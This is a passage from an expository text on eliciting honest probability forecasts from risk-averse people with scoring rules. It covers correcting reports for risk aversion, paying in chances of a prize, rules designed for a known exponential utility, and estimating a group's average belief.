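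He also expects his attitude to risk to change during the season. A forecaster who wants to win would avoid risk when leading and seek it when far behind. A single γ can't describe this behaviour, because exponential utility makes the best report independent of points already earned.

### Correcting the report

If the power law holds, an employer can recover a forecaster's belief from his report by raising the reported probabilities to the power 1+γ and rescaling them to sum to 1. He needs to know γ to do this, and any uncertainty about γ makes the recovered belief uncertain too. For Bland's report of 0.733, the same one-standard-deviation range of γ gives beliefs from 0.75 to 0.84.

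Correction also magnifies small errors in the report, because it multiplies the log-odds by 1+γ. If γ is 9, a forecaster with a belief of 0.8 reports 0.535. The employer's correction gives 0.77 if she rounds this to 0.53 and 0.83 if she rounds it to 0.54.

People may not have exponential utility, or may not maximise expected utility at all. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) therefore proposed a correction for both risk attitude and probability weighting, which means acting as if probabilities were larger or smaller than they are. *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to modern theories of choice that depart from expected utility, and showed in an experiment that it was feasible. The experiment asked people how likely various statements were to be true, for example that snow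 fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.

The experimenter can make this kind of correction without a formula for anyone's utility. He asks the forecaster about draws whose probabilities he knows and records what she reports for each. If she reports two thirds for a draw with a known probability of 0.8, he interprets a later report of two thirds for snow as 0.8. The method is laborious because he has to ask each forecaster about enough draws to trace her own curve of reports against probabilities.

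The method can't correct for a forecaster's doubt about a weather model, because that doubt doesn't affect reports about known draws. If a forecaster's best guess is 0.8 but such doubt leads them to report two thirds, the method leaves the report at two thirds.

### Smaller rewards

Instead of measuring γ, the employer can make it small by reducing b. When γ is small, tempering lowers the log-odds by roughly a fraction γ, and the probability changes by about

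γ × p(1−p) × log[p/(1−p)].

This expression is largest at a belief of about 0.82, where it is about 0.22γ. An employer who knows only an upper limit on risk aversion can therefore choose a b that keeps the shift as small as he likes. Chambers and colleagues prove more generally that, given such a limit, one can construct from any proper scoring rule another that keeps every misreport within a chosen margin.

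A small reward gives the forecaster little reason to think carefully. At the top of Karimi and Dimitrov's range, 0.046 per dollar, b must be no more than about $1 to keep the shift below 0.01. At that b, a risk-neutral person who believes 0.8 but reports 0.7 loses less than three cents on average. Research that would move her from even odds to a belief of 0.8 or 0.2 is worth 19 cents to her. The employer may get an honest report of a belief the forecaster has hardly considered.

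Smaller rewards also achieve nothing with a forecaster who has constant relative risk aversion, since her report doesn't depend on b.

### Paying in chances of a prize

The employer could instead offer a fixed prize and let the score determine the forecaster's chance of winning it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller trace the idea to Smith (1961), who imagined hiding a diamond in a large pile of beeswax, so that each piece of wax has a chance of containing the diamond.

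When a forecaster can only win or not win a fixed prize, the curvature of her utility for money doesn't affect which report is best for her. Let her utility be 1 if she wins and 0 if she doesn't. Her score is her chance of winning, so her expected utility equals her expected score. Suppose she reports a probability q of rain, and a quadratic score sets her chance of winning at 1 − (1−q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives her a 96 per cent chance of winning if it rains and a 36 per cent chance if it doesn't, or 84 per cent overall. Any other report gives her a lower overall chance, however much she dislikes risk.

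In *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) present payment in chances as a general principle for eliciting honest opinions when the employer doesn't know the forecaster's attitude to risk.

The logarithmic score can fall to minus infinity, but a chance can't go below zero, so the employer has to restrict the reports to use this scheme. If he allows no probability below 0.1, he can set the chance of winning at 1 + log q/log 10. A forecaster with a belief of 0.8 then raises her overall chance of winning by 8.4 percentage points if she reports 0.8 instead of 0.5. But a forecaster with a belief of 0.95 has to report 0.9. Lowering the limit to 0.001 lets her report 0.95, but it spreads the same range of chances over a wider range of reports, so the gain from reporting a belief of 0.8 honestly falls to 2.8 points.

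Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller describe the experimental evidence on whether lottery payments work as mixed, citing Kagel and Roth (1997) and Selten and colleagues (1999). One possible reason is that the theory requires the forecaster to combine two stages of chance, the weather and the draw for the prize, into one overall probability. If she does, she needs only to prefer a higher overall chance to a lower one for honest reporting to be her best choice. If she evaluates the draw separately, and values a chance c of winning at √c, for example, the square root acts as a concave utility for tickets. With a belief of 0.8 and the quadratic rule above, she then reports about 0.737.

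### Changing the payment for a known risk attitude

If the employer knows the forecaster's utility function, he can choose a proper score and pay her the amount of money whose utility to her equals that score. She then maximises the expected score, so she reports her belief. Savage called this paying in "utiles". Bickel credits the result to Winkler (1969). Liu and Saona cite a version by Fang and colleagues (2010), who add the condition that every score must equal the utility of some possible payment.

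For exponential utility with γ above zero and the logarithmic score, the payment s must satisfy

(1 − e^(−γs))/γ = log q.

Solving for s gives

s = −(1/γ) log(1 − γ log q).

Since log q is never positive, 1 − γ log q is at least 1, so the payment is defined for every positive q. Her expected utility is Σ p(x) log q(x), which is maximised only at q = p, for the same reason that the logarithmic score is strictly proper for a risk-neutral forecaster.

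A small increase in q(x) raises the payment at the rate 1/[q(x)(1 − γ log q(x))], and the forecaster's marginal utility is e^(−γs) = 1 − γ log q(x). Their product is 1/q(x), as it is for a risk-neutral forecaster under the logarithmic score. If she reports honestly, multiplying this by her belief gives 1 for every outcome, so she gains nothing by moving probability between outcomes.

As γ tends to zero, log(1 − γ log q) is approximately −γ log q − γ²(log q)²/2, so

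s ≈ log q + (γ/2)(log q)²,

which tends to log q. The payments below show the same convergence.

| Probability given to what happened | Log score | Payment for γ = 0.1 | Payment for γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.221 | −0.201 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.670 | −0.527 |
| 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.492 | −0.959 |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | −3.788 | −1.724 |
| 0.0001 | −9.210 | −6.529 | −2.323 |

The new payment imposes a smaller loss than the logarithmic score when an outcome the forecaster reported as unlikely occurs. A risk-averse forecaster feels a large loss more than proportionally, so a smaller loss of money affects her as much as the full logarithmic penalty affects a risk-neutral forecaster.

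The formula doesn't extend to every risk-seeker. At γ = −0.5 no payment has a utility below −2, so no payment can match the logarithmic score of a report below e^(−2), or about 0.135. For such a forecaster the employer must start from a bounded proper score and scale it to fit the range of possible utilities.

An error in γ also causes distortion. In this table, the forecaster's belief is 0.8 and the employer designed the payment for γ = 1.

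| Forecaster's actual γ | Report under the log score | Report under the payment for γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 0.716 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.614 | 0.707 |

If she is in fact risk-neutral, the payment pushes her report above 0.8 by about as much as risk aversion would have pulled it below 0.8 under the ordinary score. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller warn that measurements of risk aversion are always noisy and usually assume a particular family of utility functions, and that a person's attitude to risk can change with her emotional state.

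Even with the right γ, the forecaster stops reporting her true beliefs if the employer adds the payments for related questions. For example, if he pays her twice for the same question, she reports 0.707, as in the last row.

### All the rules for a known exponential utility

The payment above is one of many that work for a given γ. Liu and Saona describe all of them for a forecaster with exponential utility. Their parameter θ is her risk aversion per unit of payment, and they call a rule proper if no report does better than an honest one.

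A forecaster with exponential utility chooses the report that minimizes the expected value of A = e^(−θs), where s is her payment. For a fixed report, this expected value is linear in her probability p of a yes-or-no event, because it weights A's two possible values by p and 1 − p. Each report therefore corresponds to a line, and at each p she chooses the report whose line is lowest. The lower boundary of these lines is a concave function, G. Every line lies on or above G, so honesty is optimal if the line for each report q touches G at p = q.

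Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for θ if and only if it has the form

s(q, x) = −(1/θ) log[G(q) + g(q)(x − q)],

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, G is positive and concave, and g(q) is the slope of a line that touches G at q from above. The same result holds for any finite number of outcomes, with planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents in place of lines. It is the counterpart of Savage's theorem for risk-neutral forecasters, in which the function is convex and the payments themselves lie on the lines.

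To get the worked example, take θ = γ and let G(q) be 1 + γ times the entropy of the report:

G(q) = 1 − γ[q log q + (1−q) log(1−q)].

The expression in brackets equals 1 − γ log q when x = 1 and 1 − γ log(1−q) when x = 0. Its slope in x is −γ log[q/(1−q)].

### Rules for an unknown risk attitude

With a payment rule that was proper for every θ, the employer wouldn't need to measure risk aversion. Liu and Saona prove that with two outcomes, such a rule reveals at most which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely. Only two kinds of rule qualify, though there is a little more freedom for reports of complete certainty. In one, the payment doesn't depend on the report. In the other, the employer pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the forecaster calls more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't, so reports of 0.6 and 0.9 earn the same.

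The proof begins with extreme risk aversion, where the forecaster cares only about a report's worst payment. If one report had a better worst payment than another, she would choose it over the other whatever she believed, so all reports short of certainty must have the same worst payment.

If two reports both bring this worst payment when it rains, they must also pay the same on a dry day, because otherwise everyone would prefer the one that paid more. The same reasoning applies to reports that bring the worst payment on a dry day. The employer can therefore offer at most two pairs of payments, one that pays more on a wet day and one that pays more on a dry day. The two higher payments must be equal for forecasters of every θ to switch between the pairs at a belief of one half.

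One might hope to escape the theorem by excluding extreme risk aversion. For a rule whose payments vary smoothly with the report, exact honesty fails even if θ can take only two known values. Write s₁ and s₀ for the payments on wet and dry days, and s₁′ and s₀′ for their rates of change with the report. At an honest optimum,

p s₁′ e^(−θs₁) = −(1−p) s₀′ e^(−θs₀).

If the payments change with the report, this equation can hold for two values of θ only if s₁ equals s₀. If s₁ equals s₀ over a range of reports, then s₁′ also equals s₀′, and by the equation both must be zero. The payments therefore don't change with the report in that range.

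An employer who knows an upper limit on θ must therefore accept approximately honest reports, though the construction of Chambers and colleagues can bring them as close to honest as he likes. Alternatively, he can pay in lottery tickets, because the theorem covers only payments that depend solely on the report and the outcome. Liu and Saona report a similar finding by Lambert (2011) for a broad class of preferences. Fixed payments can generally elicit only whether a belief is above or below one half, while randomising over fixed prizes can elicit the exact probability.

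A rule that reveals only the likelier outcome may be the best way to encourage research. Liu and Saona consider a forecaster who starts at even odds and can pay for a signal that will move her belief to 0.75 or 0.25. She receives 1 if the outcome she calls likelier occurs and 0 otherwise. If she is risk-neutral, she will pay up to 0.25 for the signal. Under the quadratic payment 1 − (x − q)², which also ranges from 0 to 1, the signal is worth only 0.0625 to her. The quadratic payment would reveal her exact belief, but the signal might then be too expensive for her to buy.

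They prove that for two outcomes and payments limited to this range, some rule that distinguishes only reports above the starting belief from those below it always gives the strongest incentive to buy information. Risk aversion can raise or lower the incentive. In the same example, the incentive rises from 0.25 to about 0.263 at θ = log 2, then falls towards zero as θ grows.

### The average belief of a group

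An employer with many forecasters may not need to know how risk-averse each one is. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose a way to estimate the group's mean belief from the reports and the distribution of risk aversion, γ, in the population. For each report, the employer works out the belief that would have produced it under each possible γ, and averages these beliefs using the distribution of γ. He then averages the results over all forecasters.

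The claim that this estimate converges to the true mean belief as the group grows is false in general. If everyone believes 0.6, but half the forecasters have γ = 0 and the other half have γ = 3, the first half report 0.600 and the second half 0.525.

| Report | Belief if γ = 0 | Belief if γ = 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.835 | 0.718 |
| 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 0.563 |

The estimate tends to 0.640 no matter how many forecasters the employer asks. The proof averages over the risk attitudes of the whole population, but it should average over only those of people who give a particular report, because a report is evidence about γ. Here, everyone who reports 0.600 is risk-neutral, so the 0.835 in the first row should have no weight.

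In simulations by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, the estimator did well with as few as 20 forecasters, and overestimating the group's risk aversion did only modest harm. The bias is small when risk attitudes vary little, and it disappears when everyone has the same γ. They also suggest that if people are more honest than the theory implies, the employer can compensate by assuming a less risk-averse population.

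For the logarithmic score and exponential utility, the power law implies that each forecaster's reported log-odds are α times the log-odds of her belief. If risk attitudes are independent of beliefs, dividing the average reported log-odds by the average α therefore gives an estimate that converges to the average log-odds of the beliefs. In the example, the reported log-odds average 0.253 and α averages 0.625, so the estimate is 0.405, the log-odds of 0.6.

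This recovers the mean of the log-odds, which generally differs from the log-odds of the mean probability when beliefs vary. It also fails if more risk-averse forecasters hold systematically different beliefs. For example, if the forecasters who expect a project to fail are also the most risk-averse, their reported log-odds shrink the most, and the estimate makes the group look more optimistic than it is.
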